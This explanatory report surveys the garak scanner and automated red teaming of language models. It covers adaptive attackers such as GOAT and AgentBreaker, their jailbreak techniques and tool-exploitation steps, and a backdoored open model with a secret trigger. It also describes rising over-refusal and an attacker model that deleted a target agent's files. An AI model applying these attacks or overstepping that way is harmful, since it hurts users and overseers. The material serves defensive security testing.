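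The Fujitsu team tried to reduce mistakes by taking a majority vote of three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4. The vote agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88% of replies, slightly less than Grok alone, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvoted the best one. It also did worse than garak's default detectors on text from the training data, with 64% against 88%.

### Checking a scan by hand

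A company can measure a detector's accuracy on its own chatbot by reading some of the replies in garak's hit log and full report.

In the earlier scan of 1,000 replies, only about 53 of the 100 reported hits were real. Reading those 100 replies would reveal the false alarms. The misses are harder to find, because there are only about 13 among the 900 passes. A random sample of 100 passes would contain one or two misses on average, but about one such sample in five would contain none, and the company might then conclude that the detector misses nothing. With a sample of 300 passes, the chance of finding none falls below 1%.

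To make this reading more efficient, the company could run a model judge on all 900 passes and start with the replies that the judge marks as hits, since either the detector or the judge must be wrong about each one. It should still read a random sample of the replies that both mark as passes, because both can miss the same failure.

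## Experiments with attackers that adapt to the target

Even a perfect detector can judge only replies to the prompts a scan sends. Most of garak's probes use fixed lists of prompts, which become outdated and don't change after a refusal as a human attacker's would.

An adaptive probe uses a second language model, called the attacker model, to read each of the target's replies and write the next prompt. If the company's chatbot refuses to discuss one person's salary, the attacker model might then prompt it for the average salary in each department, including a department with only one employee. A fixed list of prompts would include that follow-up only if its author had anticipated the refusal.

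In the 2024 version of garak, Derczynski and colleagues included AutoDAN, GCG and TAP, which all build jailbreaks by repeated trial. They also included a "cached" version of each, which sends prompts from an earlier search instead of searching for new ones. The cached versions are faster, but they become outdated like any other list of prompts.

### The 2024 attack generator

The attack generator in the garak paper is a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Derczynski and colleagues started with Anthropic's collection of hostile conversations and kept those in which a toxicity classifier flagged at least one of the chatbot's replies. They then trained GPT-2 to take a chatbot's message from these conversations and produce the message the person wrote next.

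In a scan, the attacker and the target take turns for five exchanges, and the classifier scores the target's replies. Toxicity rates ranged from 1.0% to 26.7%. These rates can't be a simple measure of how strong each model's safeguards were, because an "uncensored" model called Wizard, whose developer had deliberately left refusals out of its training data, scored 5.7%, lower than GPT-3 at 10.5%.

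The paper gives the number of conversations per model as ten in the text and twenty in the table caption. These would produce 50 or 100 replies, and neither total can yield GPT-4's rate of 2.9%. Six of the seven rates match whole numbers of toxic replies out of 105, which would be 21 conversations. If that is right, GPT-3.5 gave one toxic reply and OPT 6.7B gave 28.

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker sees only the target's latest reply, so it can't build on anything from earlier in the conversation. They also say the quality of the classifier is unknown, though they used it both to choose the training conversations and to score the results. An attacker trained this way learns to provoke replies that the classifier labels toxic, including false positives.

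The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the attacker and all seven targets are long out of date. They still show that a very crude attacker could get at least one apparent failure from every target. Derczynski and colleagues also had garak save the conversations that produced hits, so that users could improve the attacker by retraining it on them.

### GOAT: an attacker that reasons about each reply

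*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) presents Meta's Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), designed to imitate ordinary users, who pick up tricks online and keep a conversation going, more than experts who spend days perfecting one prompt. The attacker is a general-purpose model with no special training in red teaming. Its instructions describe seven known techniques, such as setting a request in a fictional scenario, burying it among harmless requests, or dictating how the reply should begin.

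At each turn, the attacker model writes four things:

1. An observation about the target's last reply.
2. A thought about how close the conversation is to the goal.
3. A strategy, which can combine several techniques.
4. The next message.

The attacker model keeps the whole record, including its own reasoning, and can drop a technique that isn't working. The target receives only the attacker's message. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, the attacker usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a wider mix of techniques by the last turn.

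Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on 100 forbidden requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They ran ten conversations per request, each with at most five exchanges, and used another Meta model, Llama 3 70B, to judge every reply. A request counted as a success if any reply in its ten conversations was judged unsafe. They call the share of successful requests ASR@10. It resembles garak's hit@10, except that each attempt is a whole conversation.

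In the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) reported an ASR@10 of 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B and 94% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the 2024 version, the figures were 97% for Llama 3.1 8B, 88% for GPT-4 Turbo and 85%, the lowest, for Llama 2 7B. None of these models is recent, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

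As with hit@k, repeated attempts push these figures up. If each conversation had an independent 30% chance of working, a set of ten would include at least one success 97% of the time. The judge's false alarms also build up. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, it would record a success for about 39% of requests over 50 replies, even if the target never failed. The judge would have to be far worse than that to explain results above 90% by itself, but ASR@10 is much more sensitive to false alarms than an ordinary ASR.

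GOAT also outperformed Crescendo, an earlier automated method that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually escalates. Pavlova and colleagues gave both methods the same attacker model and the same limit of five exchanges. This limit favoured GOAT, since they found that Crescendo needs more exchanges to reach its best results. They set the limit low so that every conversation would fit in Llama 2 7B's short context window.

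GOAT did much better over several exchanges than with a single prompt. Some of that gain would come from having five chances instead of one, whether or not the attacker adapted. A comparison with five unrelated prompts from a fixed list would have separated the effect of adapting from the effect of extra attempts.

garak now includes GOAT as a probe, which AppSec Santa dates to version 0.15.0. It is a tier 1 probe, but default scans leave it out, and its own default settings make it a much weaker test than Meta's. According to garak's reference page, the attacker is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only four billion parameters, and the probe picks five JailbreakBench requests at random instead of using all 100. If a target would fail on ten of the 100 requests, a random five would include none of those ten about 58% of the time.

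The results also depend on which model plays the attacker. Meta's researchers used one trained to be helpful regardless of safety. They found that a model with safety training is less willing to play the attacker, and that the attacker needs to reason well, since it sometimes replies to its own strategy instead of carrying it out. A company that gets no hits from the default attacker should try a stronger one before treating the result as reassuring.

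garak's maintainers recommend using different models as the attacker, the target and the judge, because hits may go unrecorded when one model has several roles. They don't explain why, but a judge built on the same model as the target may well consider acceptable whatever the target was willing to write.

The probe's stopping rule also affects its score. Suppose garak holds five parallel conversations about one request, and one succeeds at the second exchange. By default, garak then ends all five and scores the latest reply in each. This gives one hit and four passes, an ASR of 20%, even though the attacker achieved its goal and the other four conversations had three exchanges left. Users can set garak to wait until every conversation has ended, but the maintainers warn that this can hide jailbreaks. The detector then checks only the final turn, so it does not count a success in an earlier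 turn.

### AgentBreaker: attacking an agent through its tools

GOAT tries to get forbidden text out of a model, while AgentBreaker tries to misuse an agent's tools. Nvidia's Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented AgentBreaker at Black Hat on 6 August 2026, and garak includes it as a probe.

If the company's chatbot can look up staff records, book hotels and send email, an AgentBreaker scan would go roughly as follows:

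1. **Mapping.** The attacker model asks the chatbot what it is for and what tools it has.
2. **Analysis.** It considers each tool in turn and looks for weaknesses. An email tool that accepts any recipient, for example, could send staff records to a stranger.
3. **Attempt.** It writes a prompt meant to exploit the weakness and sends it to the chatbot.
4. **Adaptation.** If the attempt fails, it studies all the earlier attempts on that tool and writes a better one.

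garak's version makes up to five attempts on each tool by default and stops as soon as one succeeds. Unlike GOAT, it begins a new conversation for every attempt. Lanyado and Cohen found that an agent that has refused once tends to keep refusing, and Lanyado said that models may conceal information if they suspect an attack, as SC Media reported. With a fresh start each time, the target forgets the failed attempts while the attacker model remembers them. Someone attacking a real company might not have this advantage if its staff watch for repeated attempts from one account.

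The mapping step depends on the agent describing itself accurately. An agent that leaves out a tool or invents one will misdirect the scan. Lanyado recommended asking several times, in a new conversation each time. A company testing its own agent can do better by giving garak the list of tools in a file.

The first agent that Lanyado and Cohen scanned could run commands on its computer. After one failed attempt, the attacker model deleted the agent's files, and the agent crashed. Lanyado and Cohen then restricted the attacker model to harmless demonstrations. In another early case, the attacker model wrote a command that only printed "hello world". The agent ran it, and the judge recorded a success because the expected words had appeared. Lanyado and Cohen had to change the judge to check whether an attack had any real effect.

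### Training the attacker on simulated agents

Lanyado and Cohen wanted a small model that could write attacks and that companies could run on their own machines. Leading commercial models are expensive to use and sometimes refuse to write attacks, and a company may not want to send details of its agents to another firm. But small models did worse at first, and there was no suitable data to train them on.

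The attacker model needs only plausible replies, so the researchers produced its training data with simulated agents instead of real ones. They wrote 500 profiles of agents for jobs such as IT support, personnel and finance, each with two to ten tools. They combined each profile with three reply styles and three security levels to make 4,500 agents, which they simulated with other language models. They kept the 1,000 that differed most from one another, and attacks on these produced about 5,000 training examples.

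Lanyado and Cohen used the examples to tune Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters. They tested the tuned model as an attacker against 30 agents. They measured its exploit success rate, which is the share of vulnerable tools it exploited, and its attack success rate, which is the share of its prompts that worked.

| Attacker model | Exploit success rate | Attack success rate |
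|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 68.2% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron, after further tuning | 66.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 63.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 14% |
| Nemotron, after first tuning | 59.6% | – |
| Nemotron, before tuning | 52.4% | – |

SC Media gives a range of 6.3% to 10% for attack success before tuning for open-source models as a group. Its article attributes the Gemini figures to "Gemini 3.2 Pro" in one place but mentions Gemini 3.1 Pro elsewhere. "3.2" is probably an error, since the slides from the talk give 60.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

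The two rates differ so much because an attacker can fail several times on a tool before it succeeds. Suppose an attacker tries three vulnerable tools, exploiting one on the first attempt and another on the fourth, and giving up on the last after five. Its exploit success rate is 67%, because it exploited two of the three tools, but its attack success rate is only 20%, because two of its ten prompts worked. The exploit success rate is much closer to what a company needs to know, because three failed attempts don't limit what an attacker can do once it controls a tool such as email.

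A company can't calculate that rate for its own agent, because it would first need to know which tools are vulnerable. garak reports the share of attempts that worked. In the example above, it would print "ok on 8/10", which sounds reassuring even though the agent has two exploitable tools. The useful result is the list of tools with at least one confirmed hit.

The tuned model's closeness to the commercial ones is less certain than the table suggests. The test had 50 scenarios, so the two-point gap between Nemotron and Claude Opus 4.5 amounts to about one scenario. The improvement from 52.4% to 66.1% is more convincing, at about seven scenarios, but training may not explain all of it, because Lanyado and Cohen also added several attacker models with different styles and a panel of models to comment on each plan between the first and final results. If the commercial models ran without these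 additions, the comparison partly reflects differences in the scanner's setup. Refusals may also have reduced the commercial models' successes, since the scan skipped any tool that the attacker model refused to attack.

Lanyado and Cohen put the cost of a scan at about $0.69 with a leading commercial model and $0.007 with a small open one. The research firm Gartner expects a typical Fortune 500 company to have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Scanning 150,000 agents would cost roughly $100,000 with the commercial model and $1,050 with the open one. Lanyado and Cohen claim that the overall cost falls by a factor of 75 to 125.

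One of their charts suggests a somewhat smaller saving, with the final AgentBreaker at 1.4 times the cost of the untuned model and the commercial models at 75 to 125 times. If all these multiples are relative to the untuned model's cost, AgentBreaker is between 54 and 89 times cheaper than the commercial models. The saving is large either way, but the figures are the developers' own and have changed once. A preview of the talk by Forkast gave an exploit success rate of 56% and a saving of 70 to 125 times. None of the figures includes the cost of having someone read the hits, which would probably be much higher than $0.007 per agent.

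They also don't describe an AgentBreaker scan with garak's default settings. The default attacker is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and garak's page on the matching detector lists the same model as the default judge. Using one model for both roles goes against the maintainers' own advice for GOAT. The detector also reuses any verdicts that the probe stored during the attack, so changing only the detector's model may make no difference. A partial success counts as a hit if the judge's confidence is high enough. The company should therefore confirm each hit by checking what the tool did.

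Default scans leave out AgentBreaker as well as GOAT, so a company with an agent has to request AgentBreaker by name. It is also a tier 3 probe, so its results never count towards TBSA. An agent could have a perfect TBSA even if AgentBreaker had exploited all of the agent's tools.

### Coverage and repeatability

Adaptive probes can find flaws that no fixed list would cover, such as a weakness in an email tool that only one company uses. But two scans of the same target may test different things, because the attacker model and the target both generate text partly at random. Each reply also shapes the next prompt, so a small difference early in a conversation can lead to a completely different attack. GOAT also picks its requests at random. If two scans each draw five requests from the 100, they will have none in common about 77% of the time.

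An adaptive probe's results can vary from scan to scan, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a probe finds a certain flaw in a company's chatbot in only 30% of scans. After a hit, the company rewrites the chatbot's instructions and scans again. Even if the new instructions have no effect, the second scan has a 70% chance of missing the flaw. The company would need nine clean scans in a row to bring the chance of missing an unrepaired flaw below 5%.

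A better first check is to resend the prompts that worked. garak's report contains every prompt and reply, so the company can turn a successful attack into a fixed test and run it many times before and after the repair. According to *Black Hat USA 2026*, a set of notes on the talks, researchers from the security company Dreadnode presented a replay engine at the same conference that makes an unpredictable attacker reproducible. Passing a replay shows only that the chatbot resisted the old wording, so the company still needs new adaptive scans to find out whether a different wording works.

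Comparing two targets is also difficult, because the attacker sends each one different prompts. That may be fairer, since a real attacker would also adjust to each target. But the score depends on how well the attacker model handles that target, and it changes when someone improves the attacker. In Nvidia's experiment, the measured exploit success rate rose by 13.7 points while the 30 agents stayed the same.

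*Agent Hacks Agent* (2026), a paper on red teaming agents, argues for both static and adaptive tests. Static benchmarks provide controlled measurements, but red teaming has to keep up with every new model, tool, permission and safety patch. It makes sense for the company to use fixed probes to compare one month's chatbot with the next, and adaptive ones to look for new flaws. If it also wants to compare adaptive results, it should keep the attacker model, the judge, the goals and the number of attempts the same, and run each scan several times.

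A confirmed hit from an adaptive probe is as conclusive as any other, but a scan without hits may only mean that the attacker was too weak or stopped too soon. In Nvidia's test, even the best attacker, Claude Opus 4.5, failed to exploit nearly a third of the tools that the researchers counted as vulnerable. The untuned Nemotron failed on nearly half, and its tuned version exploited some of those. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that even the latest safety-trained models of the time did not withstand simple attacks adapted to them. Someone who wants the staff records can use a better attacker model than the company did and make more than five attempts.

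## Published scans of real models and products

The most informative published scans test the same chatbot before and after its developers changed something. The underlying model and the probes stay the same, so a difference in the scores probably comes from the change. Nvidia has published two such comparisons.

### One chatbot with four levels of protection

Nvidia's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, a page in the NeMo Guardrails documentation, reports garak results for an example application named ABC bot. The bot runs on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023. Nvidia first scanned it with no protection, then added three layers one at a time. The first layer was general instructions in the prompt. The second was dialogue rails, which make the bot refuse unwanted topics, and the third was moderation rails, which have a language model check the bot's inputs and outputs.

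Nvidia reports a "protection rate" for each of twelve probe families, which is the pass rate under another name. These are eight of them:

| Probe family | No protection | Instructions | Plus dialogue rails | Plus moderation rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test strings for antivirus and spam filters | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Questions with checkable answers ("Snowball") | 34.5% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
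| Malicious code | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Text from the training data | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Encoded messages | 90.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentences that lead up to a slur | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Invented packages | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With every layer in place, nine of the twelve families reached 100%. Nvidia concluded that the application is safer with a mix of dialogue and moderation rails, and that dialogue rails alone give good protection.

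Two of the pass rates got worse. The pass rate on slurs fell by 23 points when Nvidia added the instructions, and the pass rate on DAN jailbreaks fell by almost nine points when it added the moderation rails. The documentation doesn't explain either result, but Nvidia also published the garak reports, which help explain them.

Nvidia ran garak 0.9.0.9.post1 on the version with dialogue rails on 12 December 2023, collecting five replies per prompt. The DAN family had fifteen probes, apparently with one prompt each. Two detectors checked every reply, so the family's score is based on 150 verdicts on 75 replies. The fall from 61.3% to 52.7% is a difference of 13 verdicts, which could easily be chance with only fifteen prompts.

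The two detectors also disagreed badly. One was MitigationBypass, which looks for refusal phrases. The other varied with the probe and usually looked for signs that the model had taken on the jailbreak's character. Averaged over the fifteen probes, the pass rates were:

| Detector | Instructions | Plus dialogue rails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 12% | 41% |
| Signs that the jailbreak worked | 69% | 81% |
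| Average, as in Nvidia's table | 41% | 61% |

The 61% therefore combines the results of two detectors. One marked most of the bot's replies as failures, and the other marked about one in five. The true figure probably lies between them, because the first detector tends to overcount hits and the second tends to undercount them. Both detectors showed an improvement, so it is reasonable to believe that dialogue rails helped.

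Averaging hid a similar split in the slur results. Nvidia's report on the version with instructions only lists a 39.1% pass rate from a detector for slurs and a 100% pass rate from a detector for continuations of the prompt. The bot may have repeated slurs while declining to finish the sentences. Checking this would require reading the replies, which the published summaries don't include.

A bot can also pass many of these probes by refusing to answer. One Snowball probe consists of logic puzzles, and its detector, DontStartYes, fails replies that begin with a wrong "yes". When Nvidia added dialogue rails, the pass rate on this probe rose from 60.8% to 99.8%. The rails can't have made the model better at logic, so the bot was probably declining the puzzles as off-topic.

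Nvidia's summary table omits one family of tests whose results got much worse. These tests use "glitch" strings, odd pieces of text that some models can't handle normally. With dialogue rails, the pass rate fell from 43.6% to 4.8%, probably because the detector fails any reply that doesn't repeat the string, including a polite refusal. The result would then be a false alarm for security, but also a sign that the rails were blocking harmless requests.

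Nvidia acknowledges that the experiment didn't investigate whether the guardrails block legitimate requests, and promises an analysis in a later release. Without that analysis, a company can't tell from the table whether the fully protected bot is safe and useful or refuses most requests.

### A security score before and after training

In its second comparison, reported in *Safeguard Agentic AI Systems with the NVIDIA Safety Recipe* (2025), Nvidia tested an open-weight model before and after training it further on safety data. The model's content safety score rose from 88% to 94%, and its security score, which came from garak, rose from 56% to 63%. Nvidia found no measurable loss of accuracy on other tasks.

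Nvidia defines the 63% as the percentage of probes on which the model performs above average, not as a pass rate. The average is presumably that of garak's reference models. An average model would score roughly 50%, so this one started slightly better than average and improved somewhat.

A score like this can change a lot after a small improvement, or not at all after a large one. Suppose the reference models average an 80% pass rate on a jailbreak probe. A model that improves from 79% to 81% gains credit for that probe, while one that improves from 20% to 75% gains none, even though it would be much harder to jailbreak.

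The post omits the names of the base and reference models, the list of probes, the garak version, and the number of replies per prompt. Without these details, nobody outside Nvidia can repeat the test or work out how often the model still fails. The post does support the modest claim that training moved the model above the average on some additional probes.

Despite the post's title, the scan can't have included AgentBreaker, because garak had no probe for agents with tools until 2026. The post gives no figure for refusals of harmless requests. The reported "no measurable accuracy loss" partly addresses this, but a model can keep its score on a science exam while refusing more ordinary questions that sound dangerous.

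### Single scans

Many published garak scans come from tutorials on how to use the tool. Warnecke's *AI Security in Action* shows users of the data platform Databricks how to scan a model they host there. He used garak 0.10.3.1 and its DAN probes, which loaded fifteen attacks, with five replies to each. He reports that one attack, AntiDAN, worked every time.

If the detector was right and the replies were independent, five hits out of five would make a true success rate below 55% unlikely. But Warnecke doesn't identify the target or say which detector produced the hits, and the choice of detector matters a great deal for this probe. In Nvidia's scan of ABC bot with instructions only, MitigationBypass failed all five replies to AntiDAN, while the detector written for AntiDAN passed all five. The Databricks result demonstrates the software but doesn't support conclusions about any particular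 model.

Warnecke cautions that a low attack success rate doesn't mean a model is immune. He suggests running scans automatically whenever developers change a model, and tracking the results on a dashboard.

Aracan's September 2026 tutorial for the software company Red Hat is for people who want to run a first scan on hardware they already own. It starts with a prompt injection probe, which is enough to learn how garak works but covers only one kind of failure.

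AVID's records for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 and the two Fujitsu studies are more useful to someone choosing a model, because they name their targets.

### garak and Nvidia's own releases

According to Nvidia's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, human red teaming is a critical part of the company's decisions about whether to release a model. One team concentrates on language models and another on AI systems, and both look for problems that earlier checks missed. If a model doesn't meet expectations, Nvidia postpones the release until its developers have improved it. Nvidia records the results in Model Card++, its extended format for documenting a model.

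garak's part in this is to remember what people have found. Once someone discovers an attack that works on one model, Nvidia can store it in garak and try it on others, so that the company doesn't make the same mistake twice. In its general advice on auditing models, Nvidia combines adversarial tests with ordinary software checks and a review of the logs from actual use.

The post gives no example of a postponed release, and the policy refers to red teaming in general, so this isn't evidence that a garak score has ever delayed a model.

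Outside tests also suggest that Nvidia's process leaves serious weaknesses in at least some of its models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, at 94.3%, in the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within fifteen attempts.

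If the Nemotron figure of 94.3% also allows fifteen attempts, it isn't comparable to an ordinary attack success rate. It would correspond to a success rate of about 17% per attempt, assuming the attempts are independent.

Gray Swan didn't use garak for this test, and nobody knows how the model would have done if Nvidia had no scanner. Nvidia also expects companies to put guardrails around its models. But a company that installs an open-weight model shouldn't assume it resists prompt injection just because its developer maintains a well-known security tool.

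### Tools built on garak

Red Hat uses garak inside a larger test. Its *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a feature that generates prompts in eight categories of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and malware, and varies the prompts by region, demographic group and writing style. A company can add its own categories. Red Hat gives the example of a bank that wants to test whether its chatbot discusses executives' pay.

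The assessment first sends each prompt unmodified. If the target refuses, the assessment tries a series of stronger attacks: hostile system prompts, variations on these, translation into another language (Mandarin Chinese by default), and finally TAP, the adaptive method also available as a garak probe. Once an attack works, the assessment skips the remaining ones for that prompt. A judge model evaluates the replies, two per prompt by default.

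Suppose the company tests its chatbot with 100 prompts and gets these results:

| Step | Prompts tried | Prompts that worked | Success rate at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Hostile system prompts | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Translation | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| TAP | 57 | 12 | 21% |

Red Hat's attack success rate counts each prompt once, however many attempts it took, so the result would be 55%. The chatbot answered ten of those 55 prompts without any attack, and fixing that requires changing what it answers by default. The other 45 show that attacks can overcome its refusals.

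The rates for individual steps are harder to interpret. Translation into Chinese worked on only 5% of the prompts it was tried on, but it was tried only where every earlier attack had failed. It might have worked on 30% if it had come first, so the low rate doesn't show that the company's chatbot handles Chinese well.

By default, the assessment records a refusal without using the judge if the target's server returns an HTTP error code. This makes sense when a guardrail blocks a request by returning an error. But an overloaded server also returns errors, so an unreliable chatbot could look safer than a reliable one.

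Partial answers are another weak point. The judge sorts replies into four groups: complied, rejected, alternative and other. Red Hat calls a prompt unsafe if any reply complied, and safe only if the target rejected every attempt. A partial answer counts as "alternative", so it meets neither definition. Yet half of a recipe for a dangerous chemical may still help an attacker. Red Hat offers the whole feature as a Technology Preview and doesn't recommend using it in production.

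Mozilla's 0DIN scanner is built on garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models. It includes six probes from Mozilla's bug bounty. These have an advantage over prompts written to fit a template because, according to Mozilla, each represents a technique that worked against AI systems in actual use. Mozilla scores them with JEF, its own software for measuring prohibited content, so a 0DIN score and a garak score for the same target may differ.

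Microsoft has copied part of garak into PyRIT, its own red-teaming tool. *Garak Scenarios* describes tests that hide text in 17 encodings, from Base64 to Morse code, and by default use the same texts as garak. In a sample run, GPT-4o decoded and repeated the hidden text in 18 of 20 Base64 attempts.

The 90% figure is based on a single item from garak's list of slurs, because Microsoft's example limits the data to that item. The run also included one request without the encoding, which succeeded too. The model may have been willing to repeat the word anyway, in which case the encoding bypassed nothing, but it's hard to be sure from only one plain request. According to Microsoft's output, nobody has yet formally evaluated the scorer in this configuration.

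### Model Risk Bench

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it contains shared definitions of risks, tests for them, and training methods to reduce them. According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), the suite came out alongside guidance that Nvidia and Microsoft published in October, so parts of it may have been available before the official launch.

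The guidance covers 30 specific risks, grouped into five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft also advise companies to confirm where a model file came from before testing it, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

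In a recent experiment, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model. The altered model revealed a project's credentials when its input contained a secret trigger. A garak scan would be very unlikely to include the trigger by chance, so the model could pass every probe. Checking the file against a cryptographic signature from the original developer would show that someone had altered it.

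It is unclear whether Model Risk Bench uses garak. Nvidia's launch statement, as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it, doesn't mention the scanner. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the shared risk definitions in a public ranking with five tests, none of which is garak. Four adapt existing public tests, and the company developed the fifth to check whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used.

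The ranking addresses the problem that Nvidia left open with ABC bot. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model that refused everything would rank first if only refusals of harmful requests counted. The score therefore includes the share of harmless requests that a model answers, though it gives more weight to refusals of harmful ones. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment, such as bias.

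Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. The open-weight tests fairly represent what an attacker would face, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. A company that plans to put guardrails around an open-weight model should expect a better result than the ranking shows.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) shows what testing both kinds of request can reveal. Scale AI, which sells data and training services, trained two Nemotron models to handle risks from the October guidance and tested them before and after. Lightning and Bolt are both versions of Nemotron 3.5:

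| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Over-refusal score on harmless requests (lower is better) | Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Requests to profile people that the model declined | Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Lawful versions of those requests that it completed | Bolt | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Planted instructions to waste computing time that it ignored | Bolt | 47% | 93% |

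Lightning became safer partly by refusing more requests. The first stage of its training cut the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages lowered the score to 15.3 but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A scan made up only of hostile prompts would have shown steady improvement. The company might reasonably prefer the model from the first stage, depending on how much wrongly refused requests matter to it.

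Bolt's results on profiling are more encouraging. It learned to decline requests such as flagging which job candidates are probably foreign-born, and still completed nearly all the lawful versions of those requests. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas that its training data didn't cover, so it had learned more than the specific examples. But Scale AI both designed these tests and sells the training, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

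### Adoption and reduced harm

Red Hat, Mozilla and Microsoft have each put garak or parts of it into their own tools, and Nvidia uses it on its own models. This is good evidence that engineers find it useful and would rather adapt an existing collection of attacks than start from scratch, but it doesn't show much about whether anyone is safer as a result.

Evidence that scanning has reduced harm is much weaker. The ABC bot and safety recipe results show that a developer can change a system and get better scores from garak, but neither includes a count of successful attacks on people using the product. Mozilla describes its bug bounty probes as techniques that worked "before we closed the loop". This may mean developers fixed the flaws, but Mozilla gives no figures for attacks prevented.

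Scanning can be expected to bring some benefit, because a confirmed hit gives a company something specific to repair, and an attacker who relies on well-known prompts will do worse against a chatbot whose developers have already tried them. The benefit could be small if most attackers write new prompts, or if the company improves its score by making the chatbot refuse more requests.

A company could test this by holding back some attacks from its scans. If it repaired the chatbot using half of its jailbreak prompts and the pass rate also rose on the other half, the repair would have done more than block familiar wording. To measure harm, the company would need to record confirmed attacks on the chatbot for several months before and after the repair, and it could still count only the attacks it noticed.

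## Case reports: flaws Nvidia's red team found in chatbots and retrieval applications

Nvidia's AI red team has assessed dozens of applications that use language models. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (October 2025) describes the team's three most significant findings. Some applications run code that a model wrote, some let the wrong people read or change the documents a model retrieves, and some display links and images that can carry data to an attacker. In each case the damage happens in the software around the model, which a scan of the model alone does not test.

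### Running code that a model wrote

Suppose the company's chatbot can draw charts. An employee asks for travel spending by month, the model writes a few lines of Python, and the application runs them with exec or eval, Python functions that run text as code. Nothing in this design limits the code to charts. An attacker who gets text in front of the model, by typing it or by planting it in a document, can make the model write a different program, and the application will run that too. This is called remote code execution, and it lets the attacker do whatever the application can do, such as read its files and passwords.

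Nvidia found that developers who start by running a model's code to draw charts sometimes do the same for calculations, database queries and data analysis. It prefers to have the model choose from a fixed list of actions. The model might output "bar chart, travel spending, monthly", and the developers' own code would draw the chart. A malicious prompt could still produce the wrong chart, but not a new program. If an application must run the model's code, Nvidia advises doing so in a sandbox.

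The red team's published cases of this kind go back to 2023, when Nvidia's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* described flaws in three plug-ins for LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. Each plug-in had a model turn the user's request into an instruction for another program, then passed the instruction on without checking it.

| Plug-in | Intended use | What an attacker could do | CVE number | Versions affected |
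|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm_math | Solve maths problems by writing Python | Run code on the server | CVE-2023-29374 | Before 0.0.141 |
| APIChain | Fetch data from a chosen web service | Make the server fetch any address | CVE-2023-32786 | Before 0.0.329 |
| SQLDatabaseChain | Answer questions from a database | Send the database their own queries | CVE-2023-36189 | Before 0.0.247 |

The maths plug-in was the worst of the three, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. LangChain designed it to solve problems such as finding the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. When the red team gave the model some code to repeat instead of a problem to solve, the model repeated the code and the plug-in ran it.

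Several people found this flaw independently. LangChain received the first public report on 30 January 2023 and two more in February. At the end of March, Nvidia requested a CVE number because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not yet dealt with it. Nvidia reported the other two flaws on 20 April. (Its post lists the database flaw as CVE-2023-32785, a number that the catalogue later withdrew as a duplicate, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-32785*.)

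LangChain fixed the maths attack in version 0.0.141. On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a CVE number into a separate package called langchain_experimental. This protected developers who didn't need the plug-ins, but others could still install them. The move may not have covered the web service plug-in, since Corgea's *Langchain Server-Side Request Forgery vulnerability* lists much later versions of the main library as affected.

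The experimental package then had similar flaws. According to Safety's *langchain-experimental*, attackers could bypass the fix for CVE-2023-44467, a code execution flaw, and this bypass became CVE-2024-27444. Another maths plug-in had a flaw, CVE-2024-46946, because it passed untrusted input to a library function that used eval internally.

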